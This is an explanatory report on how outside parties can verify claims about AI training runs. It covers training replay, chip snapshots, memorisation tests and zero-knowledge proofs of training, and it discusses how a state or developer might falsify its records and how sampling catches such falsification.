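# Training replay, zero-knowledge proofs and trusted execution as ways to verify AI training

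## What does it mean to verify a training run?

To verify AI training, an outside party checks what a developer or state has claimed about how it trained a model. The idea comes from arms control, where inspectors compare a country's declarations with what they find on site. Much of the work on AI verification focuses on computing power because large training runs need big, countable stocks of physical chips (UN Scientific Advisory Board, *Verification of Frontier AI*, 2025).

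Suppose two rival states have agreed that nobody will train a model with more than 10^25 floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single additions or multiplications. State A declares a run that used 9 × 10^24 FLOP. State B wants to check this, but A refuses to show B the model because anyone who copies the model's numbers has the model. State A is the prover, the party whose run is being checked. State B is the verifier, and the people it sends on site are inspectors. A company and its national regulator can also be prover and verifier.

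The limit in this example is a compute threshold, which *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) defines as an amount of computation above which a violation becomes possible. The European Union's AI Act sets such a threshold at about 10^25 operations to identify models with systemic risk, and a US executive order, revoked in 2025, set one at 10^26. Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang (2026) note in *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible* that both relied on developers to report their own figures.

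### A run is a chain of steps

A model consists mostly of weights, billions of numbers that determine how it turns an input into an output. Training starts from random weights and adjusts them in many small steps. In each step, the computers run a batch of training examples through the model (the forward pass) and measure the error in the output. They then work backwards to calculate the gradient, which describes how the error would change if each weight moved a little. An update rule, the optimiser, uses the gradient to shift the weights and reduce the error. Most optimisers also carry figures from one step to the next, such as running averages of recent gradients.

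Liu and Sharma (2026), in *Training Witnesses*, write a step as a function:

(θᵢ₊₁, sᵢ₊₁) = f(θᵢ, sᵢ, dᵢ)

Here θ stands for the weights, s for the optimiser's state, d for the batch and f for the declared procedure. The result of step i depends only on these, so anyone who has them can recompute it and compare it with the declared result, allowing for small rounding differences. A verifier can therefore check one step without checking the others. If every step is correct, each starts where the previous one ended, and the starting point is genuine, then the final model came from the declared run.

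The verifier also needs to check the initial weights. Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, points out that a prover could present weights it has already trained as the random initial ones, which would leave all the earlier computation out of the record. Shavit proposes requiring provers to generate their initial weights from a known random-number generator and a short seed, so that the verifier can regenerate them.

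A checkpoint is a saved copy of the weights and the optimiser's state at one point in the run. Developers do not normally keep one for every step because checkpoints are large. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues put the weights alone at about 810 gigabytes per copy for Llama 3.1 405B, a Meta model with 405 billion weights. Suppose State A's run had a million steps of 9 × 10^18 operations each, and A kept a checkpoint every 100 steps. That would give 10,000 segments to check. The training transcript consists of the checkpoints, code, settings, random seeds and order of the data.

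### What a prover can claim

With a true transcript in hand, a verifier could test quite different kinds of claim:

- Compute. The model's architecture and the batch size fix the number of operations in a step, so the total is a running sum. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues propose a counter that each step adds to and that may never pass the declared maximum.
- Data. Shavit's example is whether a language model's training text contains code for exploiting security holes. A softer version is that a public classifier flags less than an agreed fraction of the data.
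- Procedure, for instance what share of the steps used reinforcement learning (training by reward for successful attempts), or that there was no such phase.
- The resulting model, such as its score on an agreed test of dangerous capabilities. Here the verifier has to run the finished model as well as check its history.

The compute claim is the simplest, but it may not be very useful alone. In *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a working paper from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), Cankaya (2026) argues that compute totals are not enough to expose covert development, and asks for evidence that identifies every individual workload. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) note that a state can prove it stayed under some number of operations without establishing whether that limit keeps anyone safe.

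### The declared run and the undeclared one

Suppose State A's declaration is correct to the last digit. A could still have trained a second, larger model in the next building.

Baker and colleagues separate checking declared computation from searching for undeclared computation. For declared computation, the verifier confirms that the run happened as stated and complied with the rules. For undeclared computation, it confirms that known data centres did no other large-scale work and that there are no hidden data centres. A prover who wants to cheat will target the weakest check, so even excellent proof of the declared run is of little use if nobody counts the chips that could be used for undeclared runs.

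Replay, zero-knowledge proofs and trusted execution are mainly ways to check the declared run. Trusted chips can cover somewhat more, since they can log whatever they run, but only if the verifier knows the chips exist.

Shavit proposes that chips save fingerprints of the weights in their memory at random moments, and that inspectors check a random sample of chips. Shavit estimates that it would take 232,000 chip inspections a year to have a 90% chance of catching, within 30 days, a run of about 10^25 operations among ten million chips worldwide. That would require about 232 inspectors, slightly fewer than the International Atomic Energy Agency employs.

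Electric current is a cheaper signal. In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson (2026) clipped a sensor around a processor's supply line and fitted a model to the current drawn while the processor was idle or answering queries. The monitor caught all 188 episodes in which training was interleaved with permitted work, with a median delay of three seconds. However, an operator who secretly trains during the initial recording can cause the monitor to accept training as normal, with no visible sign that anything is wrong.

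*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a third approach, which is to record a hash of all traffic in and out of a data centre. The prover must later match this record to its declared workloads. This links the two questions, because declared work can account for the traffic only if somebody can check that the declared work is real.

### Fixing the record before the questions

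State A must not be able to rewrite its transcript once it learns what B wants to inspect, and hashes prevent this. A cryptographic hash function turns a file of any size into a short string, often 32 bytes, called a hash. Changing one bit of the file gives a completely different hash, and nobody knows a practical way to find two files with the same hash. If A gives B the hash of a checkpoint today, A can produce the checkpoint a year later and B can confirm that it is the same file. Until then, B learns nothing useful about the weights. Cryptographers call a hash used this way a commitment.

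A Merkle tree does this for many files at once. With eight checkpoints, A hashes each one, then hashes the results in pairs to get four hashes, then two, then a single root, which it publishes. To show later that checkpoint 3 was in the set, A supplies that checkpoint and three hashes: those of checkpoint 4, the pair 1–2, and the group 5–8. B hashes checkpoint 3, combines the result with each supplied hash in turn, and checks that the final hash matches the published root. The same proof takes 14 supplied hashes for 10,000 checkpoints and 20 for a million.

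Some commitments should come before training starts, because a prover who has fixed its data and settings in advance cannot invent a history to fit the final weights. Shavit favours early commitment for this reason. In the design of Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues, the prover first commits to the training specification, the dataset and the initial weights, then adds further roots at every step. Early commitment fits reinforcement learning badly, because much of its data is generated only during the run.

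A commitment shows that a record has not changed since the prover committed to it, but not that the record was true. A prover can commit to 10,000 invented checkpoints as easily as to real ones, so someone still has to check that each checkpoint follows from the one before it.

### How many segments to check

Checking every segment would take about as much computation as the original run, so the verifier checks a random sample, which it must draw only after the prover has committed to everything. If the prover knew the sample beforehand, it could do honest work on those segments and make up the others. If it could still change its files after learning the sample, it could repair the segments the verifier had picked. *OVIG* (Su, Yao and colleagues, 2026), a scheme for checking outsourced training, assumes both that the commitments are binding and that the provider cannot predict which intervals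 the audit will cover.

Let f be the fraction of segments that are false. One random check lands on a true segment with probability 1 − f. If the verifier makes k independent checks, all of them land on true segments with probability (1 − f)^k, so the chance of catching at least one false segment is

P = 1 − (1 − f)^k

To reach a chosen P, the verifier needs k ≥ ln(1 − P) / ln(1 − f) checks. With f = 1% and P = 99%, the bound is 458.2, so the verifier needs 459 checks.

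| Share of segments that are false | Checks for a 50% chance of detection | Checks for a 99% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 7 | 44 |
| 1% | 69 | 459 |
| 0.1% | 693 | 4,603 |

The formula allows the verifier to check the same segment twice. A verifier who never repeats a segment does slightly better. If m of N segments are false, k checks will find at least one false segment with probability 1 − C(N−m, k)/C(N, k), where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. For State A's 10,000 segments with 100 false ones, 459 checks give 99.1%. Ateniese, Burns and colleagues apply the same arithmetic to data storage in *Remote Data Checking Using Provable Data Possession*. They show that if a server has corrupted 1% of a 10,000-block file, 460 random checks will detect it with over 99% probability.

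The simple formula does not depend on the total number of segments. The 459 checks cover 4.6% of State A's run. If A had kept a checkpoint at every step, the same 459 checks would cover under 0.05% of the run, but A would have had to store a hundred times as many checkpoints.

B's chance of catching A depends on how A spreads the cheating across segments. Suppose A used 1.8 × 10^25 operations, twice what it declared, in two million steps. If it lists every second state and presents each pair of steps as one, every segment is false and the first check exposes it. If it instead reports the first million steps almost entirely truthfully and squeezes the other million into a single segment at the end, only one segment in 10,000 is false, and 459 random checks have a 4.6% chance of finding it. B would therefore do well to check the last segment every time, along with any segment in which the weights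 change unusually much.

Spot checks are generally weak at catching small violations. For storage, Ateniese and colleagues address this by adding redundant data, so that a small loss does no harm. Training has no equivalent fix, and a saboteur may need only a few poisoned batches. Spot checks are therefore much better suited to claims about most of a run than to claims that something never happened.

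How much certainty B needs depends on what the other side would gain by cheating and lose if caught. Shavit and Cankaya both assume a covert adversary, one that will cheat only if it can still appear innocent. Such an adversary has no reason to cheat when the chance of detection times the loss from exposure exceeds the expected gain. If exposure would wreck a treaty it values, even the detection rate in the 50% column may be enough to deter it.

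### Three routes, four yardsticks

There are three main ways to carry out a check.

In training replay, someone loads the checkpoint from the start of a chosen segment, reruns the declared steps and compares the result with the committed checkpoint at the end. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) of verification mechanisms lists rerunning a fraction of logged work on mutually trusted hardware as one option. To protect the prover's secrets, Shavit proposes doing this on a trusted cluster, a small set of computers that both sides accept and that has no outside connection.

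With a zero-knowledge proof, the prover does the extra work, producing a mathematical object that lets the verifier confirm that a computation was correct. *zkLLMPoT* (2026) explains that the verifier neither sees the secret inputs nor repeats the computation. According to *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026), the proof of a training step has to cover the forward pass, the backward pass and the weight update, all on committed data and weights.

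Trusted execution runs the training code in a protected area of the processor that the machine's owner cannot read or alter. The chip uses an internal key to sign a statement identifying the software that ran. The verifier checks the signature, but must still trust the manufacturer and assume that nobody has broken the chip open.

Four criteria help compare these methods. One is the burden on each side. The prover may lose training speed and pay for storage, while the verifier pays for machines and inspectors. Shavit expects provers to accept a 1% overhead far more readily than a 20% one, and Cankaya wants the whole system to cost less than 10% as much as the hardware it monitors, ideally less than 1%.

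Another is trust, meaning whose chips, software and staff each side must rely on. Tolerance of rounding differences also matters, because the sampling formula assumes that an honest segment always passes. If one in a thousand failed by accident, an audit of 459 segments would accuse an honest prover 37% of the time.

The last is scale. Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B, which has 405 billion weights, on 16,384 processors. The largest model on which Liu and Sharma tested their method had about 2 billion weights, about 200 times fewer.

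## How does an inspector check a run by replaying parts of it?

If State A hands over a transcript and an inspector successfully reruns part of it, State B knows that this part is consistent, but not that A's chips did the work. Shavit's 2023 protocol therefore starts at the chips and works back to the transcript.

### From the chip to the trusted cluster

Every AI chip runs firmware, the low-level software that controls it. In Shavit's design, the firmware interrupts the chip at random moments and takes a snapshot of the weights in its memory. Large models do not fit on one chip, so a snapshot usually holds only a slice of the model. The prover stores the snapshot, and the firmware keeps a hash of it in memory that no other software can write to. The timing must be random because a prover who knew the schedule could swap in harmless weights just before a snapshot. The chip must also refuse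 firmware without an approved signature, or the prover could install a version that logs nothing. With both safeguards, the prover cannot later deny that a given chip held a given set of weights.

A keeps a transcript of every run and gives B hashes of the contents. For each snapshot that inspectors find, A must then point to a transcript that leads to those weights. Small runs need transcripts too, because inspectors cannot tell from a slice of weights how large the run was. The rule about seeded initial weights stops A from presenting one long run as several short ones.

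Inspectors check a random sample of chips, either on site or at a neutral location. They compare serial numbers with a register of who owns which chip to find out whether A has secretly sold a chip or cannot produce it. They also read the logged hashes and look for signs of tampering. Someone with unlimited physical access can defeat a chip's firmware protections, but Shavit expects most such attacks to leave damage that an inspector would notice.

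The number of inspections needed depends on how few chips A can use for a run. A run of H operations that lasts T days needs at least H/(aT) chips if each performs a operations per day. If A owns C chips, a randomly chosen one took part with probability H/(aTC). It will have logged at least one snapshot in that time with probability 1 − e^(−fT), where f is the number of snapshots per day. The product of these two probabilities is q, the chance that one inspection finds evidence. With q in place of the share of false segments, the formula for sampling segments gives the number of chips to inspect in each period of T days.

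Shavit assumes one snapshot every ten days and chips that perform 10^15 operations a second. For a 30-day run of 10^25 operations hidden among 100,000 such chips, q is about 3.7%, and an inspector needs a little over 60 inspections a month for a 90% chance of detecting the run.

The guarantee applies only to runs of at least twice the limit. A snapshot from the permitted first part of a run doesn't prove a violation, since A could have stopped there. B can compensate by using half the actual limit in its calculations.

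The replay runs on the trusted cluster. A brings in the real code, data and checkpoints, and the cluster confirms that their hashes match the ones A handed over earlier. It then replays the chosen segment and measures how far the result is from the next checkpoint. Rounding differences mean the rerun will seldom reproduce the weights exactly, so its hash would usually not match the one on the chip. A therefore supplies the original snapshot, whose hash does match, and the cluster checks that the rerun is close to it. Only the verdict leaves the cluster. An invented transcript should fail at this stage if the replay covers one of the invented parts.

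According to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), the cluster may need new hardware or very strict security, because the secrets it holds could be as sensitive as the location of nuclear weapons.

Shavit also left some problems unsolved. AI chips can run climate models and other scientific programs, which the firmware cannot easily distinguish from training, so some chips would have to be exempt from logging. More seriously, nobody had a proven method for recognising a forged transcript, and the best available method came from research on a different problem.

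### Proof-of-learning

Jia, Yaghini and colleagues (2021) developed replay in *Proof-of-Learning* to settle disputes over who owns a model. If a model leaks and two parties claim to have trained it, only the real trainer should have the intermediate checkpoints and know which data went into each step. The same record would let a company check training it had outsourced to other people's computers.

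The trainer saves a checkpoint of the weights every k steps, along with the settings and a signature of the data used. The verifier first uses a statistical test to check whether the initial weights look random. For each epoch (one pass through the training data), it then measures how far the weights moved between neighbouring checkpoints and reruns the training steps that produced the Q largest moves. It accepts a move if its resulting weights are within a distance δ of the recorded ones. δ must be larger than the error in an honest replay and smaller than the distance between two models trained independently.

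Jia and colleagues tested this on two image classifiers, ResNet-20 and ResNet-50, using the small image datasets CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. Each run had 200 epochs of 390 steps. They measured error as the distance between the replayed model and the original, scaled so that 1 was the distance between two independently trained models. For ResNet-20, replaying one step at a time gave an error of at most about 0.001. Repeating the whole run from the same starting weights, with the same data in the same order, gave an error of 0.955 because tiny hardware differences built up along the way. An inspector therefore has to replay short segments.

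The verifier repeats Q × k of the S steps in each epoch. With a checkpoint at every step and Q = 1, that is 200 of 78,000 steps, or 0.26% of the run. With only one checkpoint per epoch, the verifier would have to repeat the entire run, so a trainer who stores fewer checkpoints gives the verifier more steps to repeat. Replaying only 200 steps would still reveal about 40% of the dataset to the verifier, by the formula in *Proof-of-Learning*, because each epoch uses the whole dataset again.

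The inspector checks the largest moves because genuine steps tend to be small, while a record made by joining two unrelated runs has a jump at the join. In the tests this jump was much larger than any genuine step, so checking only the largest move in each epoch found it. The same number of random checks would have had a 1 in 390 chance of finding it.

A fixed rule also lets a prover predict where the verifier will look and prepare for it. Jia and colleagues suggested adding random checks for this reason. Later researchers forged records that passed the original test with less computation than honest training, as Nguyen, Dagher and colleagues (2026) recount in *SciCheck*. The problem is harder under a treaty. *Proof-of-Learning* addressed forgers who want to avoid the expense of training, but State A has already trained its model, knows the true transcript, and might be willing to pay for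 the run twice to hide a violation.

### Were the declared data really used?

Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023) address this harder version in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*. They assume that the prover trained on one dataset, declares another, and can use as much computation as it likes to support the false claim.

Their first defence takes away the prover's freedom to choose a convenient starting point or data order. The prover hashes every item in the dataset, joins the hashes together with a short number r of its own choosing, and hashes the result:

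s = H(H(d₁) ∘ H(d₂) ∘ … ∘ H(dₙ) ∘ r)

Here H is the hash function, the d's are the data items and ∘ means joining end to end. The result s is the random seed for the run, and public generators turn it into the initial weights and the order of the data. If the prover changes one character in one document, it gets entirely different initial weights and a different order. It also cannot tailor a document to push the weights in a chosen direction, because it must fix the documents before it knows what the weights will be when the model reaches them. A verifier can recompute the seed from the hashes alone. Choi and colleagues argue heuristically that no second dataset fits the same run, but they do not claim a proof.

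The second defence is a cheap test for every segment, including those that nobody replays. It relies on the fact that a model is briefly better at text it has just trained on. For a data item d and a checkpoint W, they define

M(d, W) = average loss on held-out data − loss on d

where loss is the size of the model's error and held-out data are items kept back from training. If the declaration is true, M should jump for the items in a segment at the checkpoint that immediately follows it. If somebody made up the checkpoint, it should not.

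Researchers trained GPT-2, a language model with 124 million weights, for 18,000 steps on web text and saved 18 checkpoints. Memorisation was highest when a checkpoint was tested on the data declared for that checkpoint. They found the same pattern in Pythia, a family of public models whose developers released the exact data order, and it was clearer in a model with 1 billion weights than in one with 70 million. The pattern weakened towards the end of training, when each step changes the weights less.

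The test worked well on several kinds of false record. Checkpoints made by blending two real ones lacked the expected jump. When a false record was made by combining records from two runs, signs that the model had memorized earlier data disappeared where the two met.

The verifier can also estimate how much declared data the prover left out. It sets a threshold so that 10% of the held-out items have a jump in M below it. Items that the prover skipped should behave like held-out ones, so about 10% of them should also fall below the threshold. If 4% of the declared items fall below it, the prover can have skipped at most 40% of them. In experiments that left out 5%, 50% or 95% of a segment, this estimate consistently separated honest segments from false ones. These tests used only 1% of the training data and, together with the seed check, took about 1.3% as much computation as the training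 run.

Choi and colleagues secretly added extra data to one segment, either 50% more web text or 5% more text in the form of code from GitHub. The memorisation test did not detect the additions, because a verifier can only test items it knows about. The extra training did make the weights move unusually far, which pointed to the segment, and replaying it then exposed the mismatch. A modest amount of extra data in a few segments would escape both the memorisation test and the check on weight movement, and somebody planting a hidden behaviour would use roughly that much.

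Like other early commitments, the seed defence works only if the data, or at least large batches of them, are available before training on them begins. Choi and colleagues say their protocol therefore does not apply to reinforcement learning.

### Newer versions of replay

Memorisation lasts longer than the 2023 experiments needed it to. *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (2025) reports that language models keep detectable traces of the order of their training data, even in the text they generate. These traces give a verifier more evidence when it has the declared data, but it can still detect an undeclared document only if it knows to look for that document.

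Liu and Sharma compared the memorisation test with replay and found that the test could not reliably detect added data. Their system, which replays a random 1% of individual steps, caught additions, omissions and substitutions almost every time once the amounts were large enough to poison a model. To avoid storing a full checkpoint for every step, it multiplies the weights by a fixed set of random directions, which gives a much smaller set of numbers, and hashes those. A prover who changes the weights between steps must either alter a great many of them or change the smaller set of numbers. With the system, training a 2-billion-weight model took at most 1.19 times as long.

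The replays happen during training, on the trainer's own machines, controlled by a program that the trainer supposedly cannot copy or alter. Liu and Sharma designed the system for research leaderboards, where that assumption may be good enough, but State B would have much less reason to accept it.

Other designs keep the checker separate. Su and colleagues have a committee replay the sampled intervals, and the company that did the training gets paid only if every interval passes. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) divides the run into steps and the model into blocks of layers. The trainer records what passes between blocks, and after the run the client chooses which steps and layers to recompute inside a trusted execution environment. The client can therefore check part of a step, which could help when a whole step is too large for its trusted hardware.

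Nguyen and colleagues measured how often replaying random segments catches invented ones. Their models had at most 500,000 weights, nearly a million times fewer than Llama 3.1 405B, so the results are little help in estimating the cost of replay at the frontier, but they do test the sampling formula. With ten replayed segments, the formula predicts that at most 35% of runs will escape detection when a tenth of the run is invented, and at most 3% when three tenths are. The measured rates were 31–49% and 2–4%. Most of the excess over the predicted limits was due to chance in which segments were selected.

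One escape occurred even though the replay covered a partly false segment, in which 35 of the 50 steps were genuine and the rest were missing. The error was 0.58, below that model's threshold of 0.65, which was high because its honest replays were so noisy. A loose threshold can let a partly false segment pass, a problem that bit-exact comparison would avoid.

They also tried to detect invented runs without replay, by looking for oddities in the gradient statistics that the trainer reported. None of their three detectors did much better than chance at telling invented runs from honest ones, because the forger had copied its statistics from real training.

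### A budget of 1%

Suppose B can afford to replay 1% of the 10,000 segments in State A's run. It draws 100 different segments at random after A has committed to the whole record. The chance of finding at least one false segment is then:

| False segments out of 10,000 | Chance of detection with 100 replays |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0% |
| 10 | 9.6% |
| 50 | 39.6% |
| 100 | 63.6% |
| 500 | 99.4% |

These figures assume that a replay always exposes a false segment. At Shavit's figure of 10^15 operations a second per chip, the 100 replays would take about 104 chips ten days.

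If A falsifies 100 segments in one run, it escapes detection more than a third of the time. But if it did so in each of five runs, it would pass all five audits only 0.6% of the time.

B could also use 20 of its 100 replays to check the last segment and the 19 segments where the weights moved most, then choose the other 80 at random. Against 100 false segments that look ordinary, this lowers the chance of detection from 64% to about 55%. But if A has hidden a large amount of training in one segment and the jump in the weights stands out, B's chance of finding it rises from 1% to near certainty. I expect most verifiers would accept that tradeoff.

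Shorter segments help too, but they require more storage. If A had to keep a checkpoint at every step, B could replay 10,000 single steps within the same budget, and A would have practically no chance of falsifying 1% of the steps unnoticed. Random sampling would still catch a single false step only 1% of the time, because the chance of catching it equals the share of the run that B replays. In the experiments of Nguyen and colleagues, that share was between 1.5% and 12%.

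Nguyen and colleagues point out that if the verifier announces which segments it will replay epoch by epoch, the prover will know when no more checks are coming and can safely fabricate the rest of the run. B also needs to confirm that each segment starts with exactly the weights the previous one ended with, and that the last segment ends with the model A declared. Otherwise A could submit honest segments from one run and the finished model from another. These comparisons need only hashes, so B can make them for all 10,000 segments.

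### Reading the program

If all 100 replays match, B knows that the declared code turns the declared starting weights and data into the declared results in those 100 segments. B does not yet know whether the code is training code.

Baker and colleagues describe a program that overwrites the weights with values the prover worked out beforehand and stored in the "data", without ever calculating a gradient. This program would pass every replay, on any hardware, while the real training went unrecorded. Sampling more segments would not help, because every segment is reproducible.

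Somebody therefore has to read the code and decide whether it does what A says. Jia and colleagues would accept only training algorithms from a known list, unless an algorithm comes with its own evidence. This would make the reading much shorter for standard methods.

The data need a similar check. A replay can confirm that a batch came from the committed dataset, but if the treaty bans training on code for exploiting security holes, a person or a classifier still has to examine the batch's contents. Shavit would run such checks on the trusted cluster so that the data never leave it. The training code is harder to protect this way if people have to read it, and its departures from standard methods are probably what a frontier developer least wants a rival's inspectors to see.

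## How does a zero-knowledge proof of training work, and how large a model has one covered?

Replay requires State A to bring its weights, data and code to a trusted cluster. With a zero-knowledge proof, A keeps them on its own machines, does extra computation there and sends State B a file to check.

Proving training takes a lot of extra computation. Researchers have proved full training steps for networks with up to about 10 million weights. They have also proved single fine-tuning steps for language models with up to 13 billion weights, but those steps changed only a small add-on to the model.

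### What the proof guarantees

Take one step of A's run. A has committed to the old weights, the new weights and the batch of data, and it claims that the declared procedure turns the old weights into the new ones. *zkLLMPoT* lists four properties that a proof of this kind should have:

- Completeness: if the claim is true and A follows the protocol, B accepts the proof.
- Soundness: if the claim is false, B accepts only with negligible probability, whatever A tries. This assumes that A cannot break the underlying cryptography. For its own protocol, *zkLLMPoT* puts A's chance of success at about 1 in 2^127.
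- Zero knowledge: B learns that the claim is true and nothing else about the hidden data. To show this, cryptographers describe how someone without the data could produce messages that B could not tell apart from A's. If that is possible, A's messages cannot contain anything useful about the data.
- Succinctness: the size of the proof and the time to check it grow more slowly than the computation it covers.

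A sound proof of every training step gives B much stronger assurance than spot checks do, because one wrong number makes the proof fail. With 459 random replays, B will probably miss a single false segment among 10,000. However, like a replayed transcript, a proof doesn't show which chips did the work or what else they did.

### From a training step to equations

The prover has to express the whole computation as equations over a finite field. The simplest finite field is the set of whole numbers from 0 to p − 1, where p is a prime and the count starts again at 0 after p − 1. With p = 97, for example, 50 + 60 = 13, and 94 stands for −3 because 94 + 3 = 97, which wraps around to 0. *zkLLMPoT* uses a prime of about 2^255.

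Weights are mostly fractions, so the prover multiplies them by a fixed scale and rounds to whole numbers. With a scale of 10 and p = 97, 0.5 becomes 5 and −0.3 becomes 94. Their product is 470, or 82 after subtracting 97 four times. 82 represents −15, which at a scale of 100 is −0.15, the correct answer. The prover then has to round the result back to the original scale and prove that it rounded correctly.

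Every addition and multiplication in the training step gives an equation between field elements. Cryptographers call the set of hidden values, including all intermediate results, the witness. The prover must show that it knows a witness satisfying every equation.

Most of these equations come from matrix multiplication. Multiplying two n × n matrices by the ordinary method takes n³ multiplications, while applying a function to each entry of the result takes n² operations. For n = 4,096, that is 69 billion against 17 million. According to *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI*, one forward pass of a 7-billion-weight model over 2,048 tokens (word pieces) takes around 10^13 multiplications and additions. A practical proof must therefore check a whole matrix product at once.

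### Checking a product without redoing it

In the 1970s the computer scientist Rūsiņš Freivalds found a cheap test for matrix products. In the example below, A, B and C are matrices, not states, and semicolons separate their rows. The prover claims that AB = C, where

A = [1 2; 3 4], B = [5 6; 7 8], C = [19 22; 43 50]

Instead of recomputing AB, the verifier picks a random column of numbers r and tests whether A(Br) = Cr. With r = (2, 3):

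- Br = (5·2 + 6·3, 7·2 + 8·3) = (28, 38)
- A(Br) = (1·28 + 2·38, 3·28 + 4·38) = (104, 236)
- Cr = (19·2 + 22·3, 43·2 + 50·3) = (104, 236)

The two sides match. If the prover had written 51 instead of 50, Cr would have been (104, 239) and the test would have failed. The test would miss that error only if the second number in r were 0, which has a probability of 1/p, and no other false C is more likely to pass.

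For matrices this small, the test takes 12 multiplications, more than the 8 needed to compute the product itself. For matrices with 4,096 rows and columns, it takes about 50 million instead of 69 billion. The test requires exact arithmetic, because the rounding in ordinary floating-point training would make honestly computed products fail.

Freivalds' test also requires the verifier to see all three matrices. The sum-check protocol, from the early 1990s, avoids this. Take the bottom-right entry of C, which is 3·6 + 4·8 = 50. The line a(x) = 3 + x passes through 3 at x = 0 and 4 at x = 1, and the line b(x) = 6 + 2x passes through 6 and 8. The claim is now that a(0)b(0) + a(1)b(1) = 50, and the two sides check it as follows:

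1. The prover multiplies the two lines and sends the result, g(x) = 18 + 12x + 2x².
2. The verifier checks that g(0) + g(1) = 18 + 32 = 50.
3. The verifier picks a random x, say 5, and calculates g(5) = 128.
4. The prover supplies a(5) = 8 and b(5) = 16, and proves that these values agree with its commitments to A and B. Their product is 128, so the verifier accepts.

A prover who claimed 51 would have to send a different g. Two different quadratic curves meet at at most two points, so a random x exposes the false claim with probability at least 1 − 2/p.

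Longer sums take more rounds, but each round halves the number of terms, so 4,096 terms need only 12 rounds. The verifier doesn't have to repeat this for every entry of C, because the protocol combines all the entries at random before it starts, much as r does in Freivalds' test.

Step 4 needs a special commitment because, with an ordinary hash, the prover could not prove the value of a line at x = 5 without revealing the numbers behind it. The commitment also needs added randomness, because rounded weights take few likely values. Without the randomness, a verifier could guess a row of weights, compute its commitment and check the guess. *zkLLMPoT* therefore adds a fresh random number to each row, and it also masks the polynomials that the prover sends.

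The prover covers a whole model by starting at the output and working backwards. Each sum-check turns a claim about a layer's output into a claim about its weights and a claim about its input. The prover uses the commitment to prove the claim about the weights. The input is the previous layer's output, so the prover repeats the procedure on that layer.

So far the verifier has had to be present to choose random numbers. *zkLoRA* (Liao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) instead generates them by hashing all the commitments and messages up to that point. The prover cannot predict the numbers before fixing those messages, so the proof becomes a file anyone can check later.

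### Lookup tables

Neural networks also use functions that are awkward to write as additions and multiplications, such as softmax, which uses exponentials to turn a list of scores into shares that add up to one. For these functions, both sides use a public table that lists each permitted input with its rounded output. The prover then shows that every input–output pair in its computation appears in the table.

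The prover and verifier first use a random number to merge each pair into a single field element. They then pick another random number β and test whether

Σ 1/(β + sᵢ) = Σ mⱼ/(β + tⱼ)

Here the s's are the merged pairs the prover used, the t's are those in the table, and mⱼ is the number of times the prover used entry j. A pair that isn't in the table adds a term on the left that nothing on the right can cancel, except for a very unlikely choice of β. In *zkLLMPoT* the verifier builds the table itself, because a prover who could choose the table could replace the function with a different one.

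A single table for softmax would be enormous, so Liao and colleagues split each input into five digits and use a table of 65,536 entries for each digit.

Sum-check proves matrix products so quickly that other operations take up most of the proving time. *zkLLMPoT* measured proving times of 41 to 59 seconds on models with 1.1 to 1.5 billion weights. Multiplying by the weights took only 4 to 6 seconds of that, while softmax took more than half.

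Proving is still far slower than running the model. AI chips are fast because they have special circuits for 8-bit and 16-bit numbers, while many proof systems work with numbers of about 256 bits. A chip has to split each multiplication of these larger numbers into several smaller ones. The prover also has to commit to much of the witness, and the witness for training is far larger than the model.

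### Why training is harder than inference

Running a finished model, called inference, needs only a forward pass. Training adds a backward pass, which usually takes about twice as many operations as the forward pass, and the derivatives of functions such as softmax need their own proofs. AdamW, a common optimiser, keeps two running averages for every weight and divides one by the square root of the other. The prover has to account for these averages as well as the weights.

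Proving training also takes a lot of memory. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* reports that proving one fine-tuning step on a 7-billion-weight model allocates about 2.9 terabytes of chip memory in total. The step fits on a single 80-gigabyte chip only because the prover handles one layer at a time.

Ordinary training changes every weight at every step, so the prover must commit to the weights again each time, whereas in inference it can commit once and reuse the commitment. *zkLLMPoT* measured a commitment time of 124 to 142 seconds per billion weights on one Nvidia A100 chip. At that rate, the prover would need about half an hour per step just to commit to the new weights of a 13-billion-weight model.

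Researchers have therefore concentrated on low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a form of fine-tuning that freezes a weight matrix W and trains two narrow matrices whose product it adds to W. If W has 4,096 rows and columns, it contains 16.8 million weights. With a rank of 8, the two narrow matrices contain 65,536 in total. The prover still has to cover the forward and backward passes through the frozen model, but it can reuse the commitment to the frozen weights and has far fewer updates to prove.

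### Folding many steps into one proof

As in replay, the verifier also needs to know that each step starts where the previous one ended. With one proof per step, the verifier would have to store, check and link a million proofs for a run of a million steps.

Recursion shortens this. Checking a proof is a computation, so the prover can turn it into equations and prove that it was done correctly. The prover takes the proofs for steps 1 and 2, checks both, confirms that step 2 starts where step 1 ended, and produces one proof that these checks passed. It does the same for steps 3 and 4, then combines the two results. Fourteen rounds of pairing are enough to reduce the proofs for 10,000 steps to one.

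*Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (Akgül, Borg and colleagues, 2025) describes a LoRA system that works this way. The paper reports that each step's proof takes up 220 kilobytes, so 10,000 of them would take up 2.2 gigabytes. Folding them produced a single 2.6-megabyte proof, which a laptop checked in 0.13 seconds. The folding took 8.7 minutes on four chips.

Recursion reduces the verifier's work, but the prover must still prove each training step. Akgül and colleagues report 16.8 seconds per step, so proving 10,000 steps one after another would take about 47 hours.

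### The record so far

According to *zkLLMPoT*, Garg and colleagues built the first practical proofs of training in 2023, for logistic regression, a simple statistical model. Such a proof shows that a committed model came from running the declared algorithm on committed data, which is what a treaty verifier would want to know. When *zkLLMPoT* reran the system with about 1,000 weights, making the commitments took an hour and producing the proof took ten minutes.

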